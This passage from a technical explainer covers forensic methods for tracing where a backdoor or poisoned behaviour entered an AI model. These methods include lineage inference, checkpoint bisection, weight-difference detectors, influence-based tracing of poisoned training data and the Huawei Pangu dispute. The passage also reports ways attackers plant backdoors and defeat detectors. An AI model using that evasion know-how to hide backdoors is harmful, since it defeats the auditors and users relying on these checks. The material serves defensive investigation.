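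A user can also receive an altered file when the original repository is clean. The agents attacked OpenAI's own systems too, where a server kept local copies of software from elsewhere. They made the server store their own image under a trusted image's name. Checking the original publisher's repository would have shown no change, even though a machine that downloaded the image from the local server could have received the substitute. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another task had used the image.

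Suppose the third party uploaded the 4-bit coding assistant before the intrusion began on 9 July, and the host downloaded it on 12 July. To rule out the intrusion as the source of the disabled certificate checks, an investigator would need the uploader's signature, or a copy or hash from before 9 July that somebody other than the hub had kept. The investigator would have to check the host's downloaded copy against this evidence, not only the hub's current file, because an intruder could have changed the hub's file and later restored it.

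## Working out which model was derived from which

To find where a change entered, an investigator compares versions of a model along the supply chain, so they need to know which versions came before the one in use. Records often don't show this. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) found in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin, and the links that uploaders do declare can be wrong. Lineage inference instead recovers family relationships from the models themselves.

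When somebody trains an existing model further, the starting model is the *parent* and the result is its *child*. Two children of the same parent are *siblings*, and the *root* is the original base model. An investigator may want to know whether two models are related, which of them came first, or how a collection of models fits into a family tree.

Similarity between two models can show that they are related, but not which is the parent, because similarity is the same in both directions. The direction matters because flaws can pass from parent to child but not from child to parent. Upload dates are only a rough guide to the direction, since a company may keep a model private for months and publish it after its descendants. How much an investigator can determine depends largely on whether they can inspect the models' weights, see only their output probabilities, or see only their answers.

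### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so a child stays close to its parent. Horwitz and colleagues' method, MoTHer, measures the distance between models *u* and *v* as

*D*(*u*, *v*) = (1/*L*) × (‖*u*₁ − *v*₁‖ + … + ‖*u*_L − *v*_L‖),

where *L* is the number of layers and each term is the distance between the two models' weights in one layer. In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps separating two models in the tree.

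LoRA allows a more precise measure than ordinary distance. A rank-8 LoRA adapter changes each layer by a combination of at most eight independent patterns. Two siblings with rank-8 adapters can therefore differ from each other by up to 16 patterns, but each differs from the parent by at most eight. Counting the patterns can distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. Using ordinary distance instead reduced accuracy from 100% to 78% on models with adapters of different ranks.

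To find the direction, MoTHer uses kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from a few extreme values. For the weights *w* in one layer, with average *μ*, it is

*k* = average of (*w* − *μ*)⁴ ÷ [average of (*w* − *μ*)²]².

The researchers found that total kurtosis across layers rises almost steadily while a model trains on general data and falls while it specialises. They suggest that general training needs a wider variety of weights than a narrow task does. Of two models in a specialised family, the one with the higher total is therefore probably the parent.

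MoTHer combines the two measures by giving every possible link a score, which is the distance between the two models plus a penalty if the kurtosis indicates the opposite direction. An algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total score, called a minimum directed spanning tree, where every model except the root has exactly one parent and no model is its own ancestor. Because the penalty is limited, a very short distance can outweigh a misleading kurtosis.

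Each collection in the main tests contained 105 image classifiers from five families. MoTHer placed and oriented 94% of the links correctly when all the models were fully fine-tuned. When the researchers quantized half the models, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. MoTHer also recovered all but one of the links among five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule for these versions because each one continued the general training. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of training took place may get the direction of the links wrong.

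Distance in the weights is also harder to use when somebody changes the network's structure, for instance by removing layers to make it smaller. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how models process information. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each piece of text draws on the pieces before it. The researchers feed a model pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and record how its attention shifts. For every part of the attention mechanism, they summarise each shift by its three largest components.

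With 60 sentence pairs, this gives each model a 60-by-60 table of how similar its responses to the different pairs are. If *K* and *K*′ are the tables for two models, after subtracting their averages, the similarity score is

tr(*KK*′) ÷ √(tr(*KK*) × tr(*K*′*K*′)),

where tr adds up the numbers on a table's diagonal. The tables have the same size even if one model has fewer layers. A version of Llama 2 that other developers had trained on another 700 billion tokens (fragments of text) still scored 0.986 against the original, and versions with parts removed scored at least 0.988.

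Whether two models count as related depends on the score an investigator requires for a match. Zhang and colleagues tested 36 models related to Llama 2 and 33 unrelated ones. When any score above 0.25 counted as a match, the test matched all 36 relatives but also eight unrelated models. A threshold of 0.9 produced no false matches but missed eight relatives. The stricter threshold is clearly better for making an accusation, though an investigator looking for leads might accept the looser one. At either threshold, a match doesn't show which model was derived from the other.

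A party can also claim the wrong parent, perhaps to take credit for a popular model. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, propose a check for a claimed pair. From the parent's initial weights *θ*₀, its final weights *θ*_P and the child's weights *θ*_C, an examiner constructs a third model:

*θ*_Δ = *θ*₀ + *θ*_P − *θ*_C.

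The third model should capture what fine-tuning changed. If the child was derived from the parent as claimed, the parent's responses to test inputs should match a combination of the child's and the third model's. The researchers describe this match as a necessary condition, so a mismatch is evidence against the claim, but a match doesn't prove it. The examiner also needs the weights from before the parent's training began, which normally only the parent's developer has.

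### Comparing the probabilities

If the weights are secret, an investigator may still be able to see the probabilities that a model gives to a text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to recover a tree with arrows showing which model was derived from which. Its main method, TRACE-Edge, relies on the fact that training a model on examples raises the probability it gives them, and that models derived from it inherit much of this increase.

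Suppose *x* is a prompt and *y* is the answer in a training example. Let *S*ₘ(*x*, *y*) be the average logarithm of the probability that model *m* gives to each token of the answer. It is always zero or negative, and closer to zero means more probable. For a task *τ*, such as translation, the method compares models *f* and *m*:

*δ*_τ(*f* → *m*) = average over the task's examples of [*S*ₘ(*x*, *y*) − *S*_f(*x*, *y*)].

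A clearly positive result suggests that somebody trained on the task between *f* and *m*. Swapping the two models reverses the sign, so the sign suggests which model came first.

If *f* is the parent of *m*, exactly one task should have a large positive difference, because the researchers assume that each step in the tree trains on one task. If *f* is a grandparent, at least two tasks should. If *f* is a descendant of *m*, at least one difference should be negative, and if the two models are on separate branches, some should be positive and others negative. The method turns this into a score for each possible link:

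*s*(*f* → *m*) = largest *δ* − max(second-largest *δ*, |smallest *δ*|).

As a small example with invented numbers, suppose somebody fine-tuned a base model on maths to make model M, then fine-tuned M on code to make a coding assistant, A. The investigator has all three and measures these average log-probabilities:

| Model | Maths examples | Code examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| M | −0.7 | −1.5 |
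| A | −0.8 | −0.8 |

A is slightly worse at maths than M because it forgot a little while learning to code. The possible links then score as follows:

| Possible link | Maths difference | Code difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → M | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Base → A | +0.4 | +0.7 | 0.3 |
| M → A | −0.1 | +0.7 | 0.6 |
| A → M | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |

The investigator knows which model is the base, so only three trees are possible. The tree in which M derives from the base and A derives from M has a total score of 1.1. The tree in which both derive directly from the base scores 0.8, and the one in which A derives from the base and M derives from A scores −0.3. TRACE-Edge picks the tree with the highest total, which is correct here.

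Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees built from three base models, two from the Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, using seven fine-tuning tasks. Twenty of the trees had seven models and five had nine. Parent-match accuracy is the share of non-root models for which a method correctly identifies the parent. Random guessing would score about 17% in a seven-model tree.

The table compares TRACE-Edge with a related method, TRACE-Set, which first estimates every task in a model's history and then looks for a parent whose history is one task shorter. It also includes a method that links the models with the most similar answers, and the guess that every model came directly from the base. The "similar examples" are the same kind as the training examples, but no model was trained on them.

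| Method | Accuracy with the actual training examples | Accuracy with similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Similar answers | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Every model came from the base | 31.7% | 31.7% |

With the actual training examples, both TRACE methods beat answer similarity by a wide margin. Without them, TRACE-Edge was only five percentage points ahead, and results varied a lot between trees. On the five trees built from the largest base model, which has 8 billion weights, it averaged 23%, worse than assuming that every model came from the base. The researchers conclude that the method detects how well a model fits particular training examples, not how good it is at the task.

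An investigator who has the weights should therefore use them. Linking models by the distance between their weights found every parent-child pair in all of these trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent. TRACE-Edge is meant for models that only their owner can inspect, and it needs the host to return the probability of any text the investigator supplies, not just of the answers the model writes.

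### Comparing only the answers

Customers of a hosted model usually see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) shows how to test whether such a model was derived from a suspected parent. The investigator sends both models the same random prompts and counts how often their answers begin with the same token. The prompts must have several plausible continuations, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be".

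Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the test needs control models that resemble the suspected parent but are known not to be ancestors. Let *μ* be the rate at which the suspected parent agrees with the hosted model and *μ*ᵢ the rate for control *i*. The test finds a relationship only if *μ* is significantly higher than every *μ*ᵢ. Suppose that over 3,000 prompts the suspected parent agrees with the hosted model 50% of the time, and the closest control 42% of the time. The standard error of the difference is

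√(2 × 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.013,

where 0.46 is the average of the two rates. The gap of 0.08 is about six standard errors, far too large to be a chance result of which prompts the investigator happened to choose. With several controls, the test requires stronger evidence for each comparison so that the overall risk of such an error stays below 5%.

The researchers applied the test to more than 600 models from Hugging Face with up to 4 billion weights, without specifying candidate parents. About 90 to 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of those that existed. Using more prompts found more of the real relationships but also produced more false ones, because the test began to pick up weak similarities unrelated to derivation. Statistical significance therefore can't replace good controls. When the researchers cut the controls to four randomly chosen models,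 the share of reported relationships that were real fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in another, more varied one. To test a coding assistant, the controls should include other coding models, or ordinary similarities between coding models will look like evidence of derivation.

Agreement between answers is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which model was derived from which, and the investigator has to supply the direction. That is easy when the suspected parent is a well-known base model, but harder when two companies each accuse the other of copying. A high rate of agreement can also come from a sibling or cousin if the real parent is not among the candidates. *Stemma* (2026) tests for a broader relationship, counting two models as related if they are the same model or linked by derivation. The test needs probabilities from the known model but only answers from the suspect, so it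 fits a case where an investigator has a published model and a host sells access to something that might be based on it.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, extend the comparison of answers to a whole family, borrowing a method from genetics. They treat a prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of it. After asking every model to continue each prompt many times, they compute the similarity of models 1 and 2 as

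*S* = Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*) *P*₂(*a*|*g*) ÷ √(Σ *P*₁(*a*|*g*)² × Σ *P*₂(*a*|*g*)²),

where *P*(*a*|*g*) is how often a model gives continuation *a* to prompt *g*, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The genetic distance is −log *S*. Since models divide text into tokens differently, the researchers compare the first four characters of each continuation. They settled on 128 prompts with 32 answers each, or 4,096 queries per model.

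A standard algorithm draws a tree from these distances. The researchers tried it on 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and the tree mostly grouped models into their known families. It also put several unrelated families near each other, including Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's Pythia, whose developers trained them on versions of the same collection of web pages. Two models can therefore be close in the tree because they share training data, even if they don't share weights.

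PhyloLM's trees are also hard to read as a history. In biology, the common ancestors of living species are extinct, so the algorithm places every species it is given at the tip of a branch. With AI models, the ancestor is often still in use and included in the sample. Mistral 7B, for example, appears at a tip next to its own descendants, as if it were their sibling. The trees have no fixed root either, so they can suggest which models to examine together but not the order in which a change could have passed between them.

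Chat services add text to the user's prompt before it reaches the model, so two models with identical weights may receive different text and give different answers. Yax and colleagues therefore analysed these services separately.

### What the assumptions cost in an investigation

TRACE-Edge addresses the question closest to an investigator's needs, but in Ogawa and colleagues' experiments it has every model in the tree, which most investigators will not. The algorithm gives every model except the root a parent, even if the real one is missing. If nobody had published M in the example above, the method would have linked A directly to the base, and an investigator might then blame the code training for a behaviour that came from the maths training. An undisclosed intermediate is quite likely in a case of tampering, because a third party who trains the coding assistant further and then quantizes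 it has no reason to publish the full-precision version.

The method also needs a list of every task used in the tree. For ordinary fine-tuning, a model card might supply this. But if somebody has secretly trained a model to disable certificate checks, that task will be missing from the list, and it is what the investigator is trying to discover. A few hundred such examples might barely affect the probabilities of ordinary maths or translation examples, so the extra training step could go unnoticed. If a fine-tuner names its tasks but keeps its data private, the investigator has to rely on similar examples, which gave much lower accuracy.

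TRACE-Edge is not designed for format conversion. Quantization doesn't train the model on any task, so all the differences between the original and the 4-bit version should be close to zero, too small to show which was derived from the other. The model files are more useful here. Rounding discards information, so a 16-bit model whose weights use the full range of values can't have come from its 4-bit version by a change of format alone.

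Merged models have two or more parents, but TRACE-Edge and MoTHer allow only one. If somebody blends the coding assistant with a second model that contains a backdoor, the tree will leave out one parent, possibly the one with the backdoor. An investigator can find more than one parent by comparing the merged model with many candidates, one pair at a time. Zhang and colleagues' pairwise method gave scores of at least 0.95 for the parents of models that others had made by blending weights. The scores were lower, about 0.79, for two sources of a merged model that its makers had instead trained to imitate several others.

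An investigator who doesn't know which model is the base model has to estimate that too. Ogawa and colleagues suggest choosing the model whose average log-probabilities vary least between tasks, since each round of fine-tuning tends to make a model better at one task and worse at others. With the actual training examples, this method identified the base model in 22 of 25 trees. With similar examples, it did so in only 15, and TRACE-Edge's parent-match accuracy dropped to 47.5%.

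Real families, such as IBM's Granite 3.1, can also be far larger than these trees of seven or nine models. MoTHer's accuracy fell from 85% on a family of 21 models to 79% on a family of 121 with more generations.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

A public dispute in July 2025 shows how far investigators can rely on a lineage test when the accused company denies the link. On 30 June, the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. In this kind of model, parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, only a few of which work on each token. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. A developer can turn an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by "upcycling", which means copying parts of the ordinary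 model to make the smaller networks and then continuing the training.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares two models using the standard deviation of their attention weights, a measure of how widely the weights are spread. The attention mechanism in each layer has four large tables of weights, called Q, K, V and O. The researchers calculate the standard deviation of each table, which gives each model four curves showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They rescale each curve to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then calculate the correlation between the two models' curves.

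The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Among known derivatives, the curves of a model that NVIDIA fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 were nearly identical to the original's, and a model that Alibaba upcycled from an older Qwen remained very similar to its parent. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also matched closely in another part of the network, which processes each token separately.

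Pangu's published code contained a second clue. TMTPost (2025), a Chinese technology news site, reported that the code included the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the allegation on 5 July. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards in doing so. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the accusers' analysis had since been deleted from GitHub, although an archived copy remained.

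Huawei's explanation could account for the copyright notice. Developers often reuse open-source code, and the program that runs a model is separate from its weights. The notice shows that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but Huawei could still have trained its own model from scratch.

The similarity of the weights is harder to dismiss. Anyone who downloads both models can repeat the calculation, so neither the deletion nor doubts about who wrote the paper affect the result. But the known cases show only that related models keep similar curves. To accuse Huawei, the researchers also need to show that unrelated models almost never have such similar curves, and twelve models are too few to establish this. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the highest came close to Pangu's 0.927. The researchers describe this range as natural variation among models that share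 training methods and infrastructure. They also say that the curves partly reflect a network's design, so a company that closely followed Qwen's design might get similar curves without copying the weights. The researchers call a coincidence extremely unlikely, but their comparisons support only the weaker conclusion that the resemblance was unusual and deserved an explanation.

Huawei's training records would be much stronger evidence. A model that starts from random weights looks very different early in training from one that starts as a copy of Qwen. If Huawei had saved early checkpoints, an examiner could inspect them and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the checkpoints led to the published model.

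### From a family tree to a list of suspects

Finding an undisclosed parent model adds stages to an investigation. If Pangu had come from Qwen, someone tracing odd behaviour in Pangu would have to consider Alibaba's training as well as Huawei's. Knowing a model's lineage can also narrow the list of suspects. If the software firm's coding assistant descends from the fine-tuner's model, investigators can rule out the developers of unrelated models and of other versions of the same base, unless the assistant's makers merged in those models or trained on their output.

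That last exception matters because a model can pick up behaviour from another model without anyone copying weights, as apparently happened with the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A tree based on weights would correctly show Llama as that model's parent but would leave out DeepSeek-R1, the more likely source of the behaviour.

With a complete and correct tree, the investigator in the coding-assistant case would know the order in which to test the models for the disabled certificate checks. But the tree would look the same whether the developer, the fine-tuner, the third party or a stranger who planted training examples had introduced the flaw.

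## Finding the version and the training data where a behaviour began

Testing the versions of the coding assistant in order should show at which stage the disabled certificate checks appeared. The same approach works within a stage if whoever did the training saved checkpoints and will share them. A long training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints, so it helps to test as few as possible.

### Searching by halves

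Suppose 16 versions follow a clean one, and the last misbehaves. The investigator tests version 8. If it misbehaves, the behaviour began in one of versions 1 to 8, and if not, in one of versions 9 to 16. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time narrows it to four versions, then two, then one. Four tests are enough because 2⁴ = 16. In general, *n* versions need log₂ *n* tests, rounded up, so 1,000 checkpoints need ten. Programmers call this method bisection and use it to find the change that broke a program.

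Each test takes many runs, because a model chooses its words partly at random and a backdoor may not work every time. If clean models never disable the check, a single bad answer is enough to show that a version has the behaviour. Clearing a version takes longer. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each triggered prompt, the chance that *n* independent runs all come out clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

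For *p* = 1%, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour falls below 5% at 299 runs. After about 300 clean runs, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that the version misbehaves on fewer than 1% of triggered prompts, but not that it never does.

The risk of error also grows with each test. If the behaviour began at version 1, all four versions the investigator tests (8, 4, 2 and 1) have it, and missing it in any of them sends the search in the wrong direction. If each test has a 5% chance of missing the behaviour, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 435 runs per version.

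Some triggers only make a behaviour more frequent. In the Tibet tests, for example, DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an investigator would need about 410 runs with the trigger and 410 without it for each version.

A behaviour may also develop gradually. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted two kinds of hidden behaviour in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. A simple backdoor, which gave a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, appeared abruptly between 640 and 832 training examples and worked every time by 896. A more complicated behaviour, which favoured one politician in certain conversations, needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations to reach a rate of 70%. When a behaviour develops gradually, the investigator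 has to decide what rate counts as misbehaving, and that choice determines which version the search identifies.

### Where the search goes wrong

If the investigator doesn't know the trigger, every version passes the test, including the last. Knowing only part of the trigger may not be enough. The assistant in the example reacts to a company's name, but perhaps only when the request also contains something the programmer's tools add. The investigator should start by replaying the exact request that produced the bad code, with the same template and system prompt.

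If a version is missing, the investigator can't narrow the search beyond the versions on either side of it. For example, if the third party trained the assistant further, quantized it and published only the 4-bit files, the investigator can establish only that the behaviour began between the fine-tuner's release and those files. If two parties worked on the model between those releases, the investigator can't tell from the search which of them introduced the behaviour.

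Halving the range also relies on the behaviour persisting once a model has acquired it. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which backdoors survived safety training, and training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour could hide it without removing it. Suppose a backdoor enters at version 3, later training hides it in versions 7 to 10, and it works again from version 11. The investigator tests version 8 and finds it clean, then tests 12, 10 and 11, and concludes that the backdoor began at version 11. But whoever made version 11 may only have done harmless training that happened to bring the behaviour back. Testing a few earlier versions, such as version 4, would reveal the mistake.

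### Comparing the weights of neighbouring versions

An investigator who has the weights of two neighbouring versions can also look directly at what changed between them. For each table of weights in the network, the difference is

Δ*W* = *W*_after − *W*_before.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this difference into separate patterns and ranks them by strength:

Δ*W* = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

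In each term, *v* is the kind of input the change responds to, *u* is the direction it pushes the output, and *σ* is its strength.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built a detector from the strongest output directions, 20 from each of two tables in every layer. The detector measures how closely the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) align with each direction as it processes text. It learns the normal range from ordinary conversations and flags anything outside it. The researchers tested the detector on nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight, it flagged at least 93% of the answers to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations.

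The detector needs the weights of the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same analysis to the final weights alone, it worked perfectly for some models and little better than chance for others. Ogawa and colleagues give this need for the base model as one reason to work out a model's lineage.

The method can also help auditors who don't know what to look for. They run many conversations through the model and read the ones that align most strongly with each direction. This reveals only behaviours that occur in those conversations, so it misses a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. In the coding-assistant case, the investigator already has a request that produces the bad code. They could check whether that request aligns unusually strongly with a direction that the fine-tuner's training added to the base model, which would point to fine-tuning.

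Another method looks for the trigger itself, without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the weight changes in a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score *s* with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

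*z* = (*s* − average clean score) ÷ standard deviation of the clean scores.

The token with the highest *z* is the candidate. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models. An investigator could then try phrases containing the candidate token until one activates the backdoor, and use that phrase to search through the versions.

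An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on this score, the method no longer identified the trigger, though the backdoors still worked every time. The score is also a sign of the backdoor rather than its mechanism, since restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values left one backdoor working 97% of the time.

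### Traces of narrow training

Training on a single topic can leave traces even in how a model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens and translated it into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data.

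The researchers then gave an AI agent these results for 33 fine-tuned models and asked it to work out what each had learned. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

These traces can partly make up for a missing version. Some of the models had gone through general chat training before the narrow training. The agent did about as well when comparing the final model with the version from before both steps, so an investigator without the intermediate version might still learn what the narrow training was about. The comparison would not show which of the two steps included the narrow training.

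The traces seem to come from overfitting. If every training example shares a topic, the model learns to represent that topic all the time. Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces considerably. When the data contained as much web text as examples on the topic, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. A coding assistant that learned to disable certificate checks from a few hundred examples among many thousands of normal ones would resemble these harder cases.

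*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same backdoored models, all based on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Each method listed words meant to describe what had changed. The best one translated the weight differences into words while allowing for how later layers transform them. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten it listed. The researchers already knew which word to look for, but an investigator would have to recognise it in the list.

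They also tried to hide the backdoors. When they penalised a model during training for departing from the base model on normal prompts, comparing activations or output probabilities no longer worked, but the comparison of weights was barely affected. Reordering the network's internal units, which doesn't change how the model behaves, had the opposite effect. No method withstood both tricks, so an investigator should use more than one. Even then, a comparison that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model wasn't tampered with. Mathematical proofs also show that some backdoors are undetectable.

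False accusations are also a risk. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the control, which had no backdoor. Similarly, the company's name might stand out in the fine-tuner's changes to the coding assistant only because the fine-tuner's data contained a lot of harmless code mentioning that company.

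### Direct edits and poisoned data

How much a comparison reveals also depends on how somebody changed the model. Banerjee and Aarne write that editing the weights directly "leaves clear forensic signatures", while poisoned training data leaves no obvious ones. They give two examples of direct edits: setting weights to zero, which is visible in the file, and adding random noise to them, which suddenly makes the model worse at predicting text. Developers routinely save checkpoints and record the model's performance at each one, so a sudden drop is easy to notice.

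Both examples are crude ways of damaging a model. An attacker can also edit weights to plant a backdoor, and a careful edit might not affect general performance. The checkpoints are still useful then, because if training had finished and the released weights differ from the last checkpoint, somebody changed them outside the training run. The same comparison would also reveal a poisoned model that an attacker trained separately and swapped in.

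Poisoning produces no such break, because the poisoned examples change the weights through normal training steps. Searching the checkpoints can show roughly when the model learned the behaviour, but the investigator then has to look for the cause in the data.

### From the version to the training examples

If the search finds that a behaviour appeared between two checkpoints, it is natural to start with the examples the model trained on in between. This requires the training data and a record, preferably tamper-evident, of the order in which it was used. All the methods for tracing a behaviour to particular examples, or to whoever supplied them, need either the training data or something the trainer computed from it and saved. A buyer or outside researcher usually has neither.

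Shan and colleagues proposed an early method, Poison Forensics, in 2022. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe how it works, starting from one known bad answer:

1. Group the training examples by how each one would change the weights.
2. Adjust the model so that it approximately forgets one group.
3. If the model still gives the bad answer, treat the group as harmless and remove it from the list of suspects.
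4. Repeat until no more groups can be ruled out.

A model that has approximately forgotten some data still differs from one that never saw it, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Even perfect forgetting can fail to identify poisoned data if the attacker plants the same poison in two places. Removing either copy alone leaves the other to produce the bad answer, so both appear harmless.

Influence estimation gives every training example a score for how much it contributed to a particular answer. One version, described in Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, relies on gradients. An example's gradient tells the trainer how to change the weights to predict that example better. If the gradients of a training example and the bad answer point the same way, training on the example made the bad answer more likely.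 With *g*ᵢ(*z*) as the gradient of training example *z* at checkpoint *i*, *g*ᵢ(*b*) as that of the bad answer, and *η*ᵢ as the size of the training steps at that point, the score is

influence of *z* = *η*₁ *g*₁(*z*)·*g*₁(*b*) + *η*₂ *g*₂(*z*)·*g*₂(*b*) + …

Hammoudeh and Lowd found that scores like this overlook many poisoned examples, because an example the model has learned well has a small gradient and therefore a low score. They solve this by comparing only the directions of the gradients, not their lengths.

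Suppose a model has only two weights and the bad answer's gradient is (1, 1). A poisoned example that the model has already learned has the gradient (0.1, 0.1), and a difficult but harmless one has (3, −1). The original formula multiplies matching entries and adds the results, giving 0.2 for the poisoned example and 2 for the harmless one, so it wrongly ranks the harmless example higher. The corrected method compares only the gradients' directions, giving 1, a perfect match, for the poisoned example and about 0.45 for the harmless one. In the researchers' tests, it often found all the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones. It requires saved checkpoints as well as the training data.

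### Tracing a contributor

Sometimes the investigator wants to know which contributor poisoned the model. In federated learning, many participants, called clients, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the server saves some of these changes along with the shared model. When somebody later reports a bad answer, the server calculates how much each client's changes contributed to it.

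An honest client can also score highly. If an attacker makes an image classifier label a certain stop sign as a speed limit, a client with many genuine pictures of speed limit signs will also have pushed the model towards that label. The researchers calculate a second score using a random input with the same label. Such honest clients tend to score highly on both, while malicious ones score highly only on the first. The researchers report that the method accurately identified malicious clients on five standard datasets.

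Rose and colleagues work on a similar problem, in which several organisations train a model together using cryptography that keeps their data secret. An older tracing method makes the model forget one organisation's data at a time, but it works poorly when an attacker spreads poisoned data across several organisations. Their method, *UTrace*, instead adds up the influence of each organisation's most relevant examples. The researchers aimed to keep false positives low because a mistaken accusation could have legal consequences for an innocent data owner.

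### CodeTracer

The coding-assistant case is close to the one that Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, had in mind when they designed CodeTracer, which they presented in July 2026. CodeTracer looks for the training files behind a piece of malicious code. It needs the fine-tuning data and one reported example of a prompt and the bad code that followed, but no checkpoints or gradients. It has three steps:

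1. A language model reads the bad code and writes a "fingerprint", which describes the security flaw and the different ways an attacker might disguise it.
2. A second program converts the bad code and every function in the training files into lists of numbers, so that code with a similar purpose gets similar numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files containing the closest matches.
3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

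The researchers tested eight attacks with three kinds of unsafe code, fine-tuning code-writing models on 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any combination, while Shan and colleagues' method missed between 17% and 89%. Tracing one bad answer took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The tool also worked with 8 million clean files, and against attackers who padded their code or added comments meant to mislead the language model.

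In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false positive rate that the researchers round to 0.00. But only 20 files were poisoned, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. That is acceptable for cleaning a dataset, but it would be a poor basis for accusing the people who wrote the flagged files.

CodeTracer also looks for resemblance, which is not the same as cause. The researchers provided some evidence of cause by removing the flagged files, after which the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. An investigator could do the same, but if the coding assistant still disabled certificate checks after retraining, the removed files might still have been part of the cause. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that any poisoned examples left in the data can bring the trigger back. In its experiments, removing only the poison that an investigator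 had found and retraining the model from scratch undid about 41% of the poisoning.

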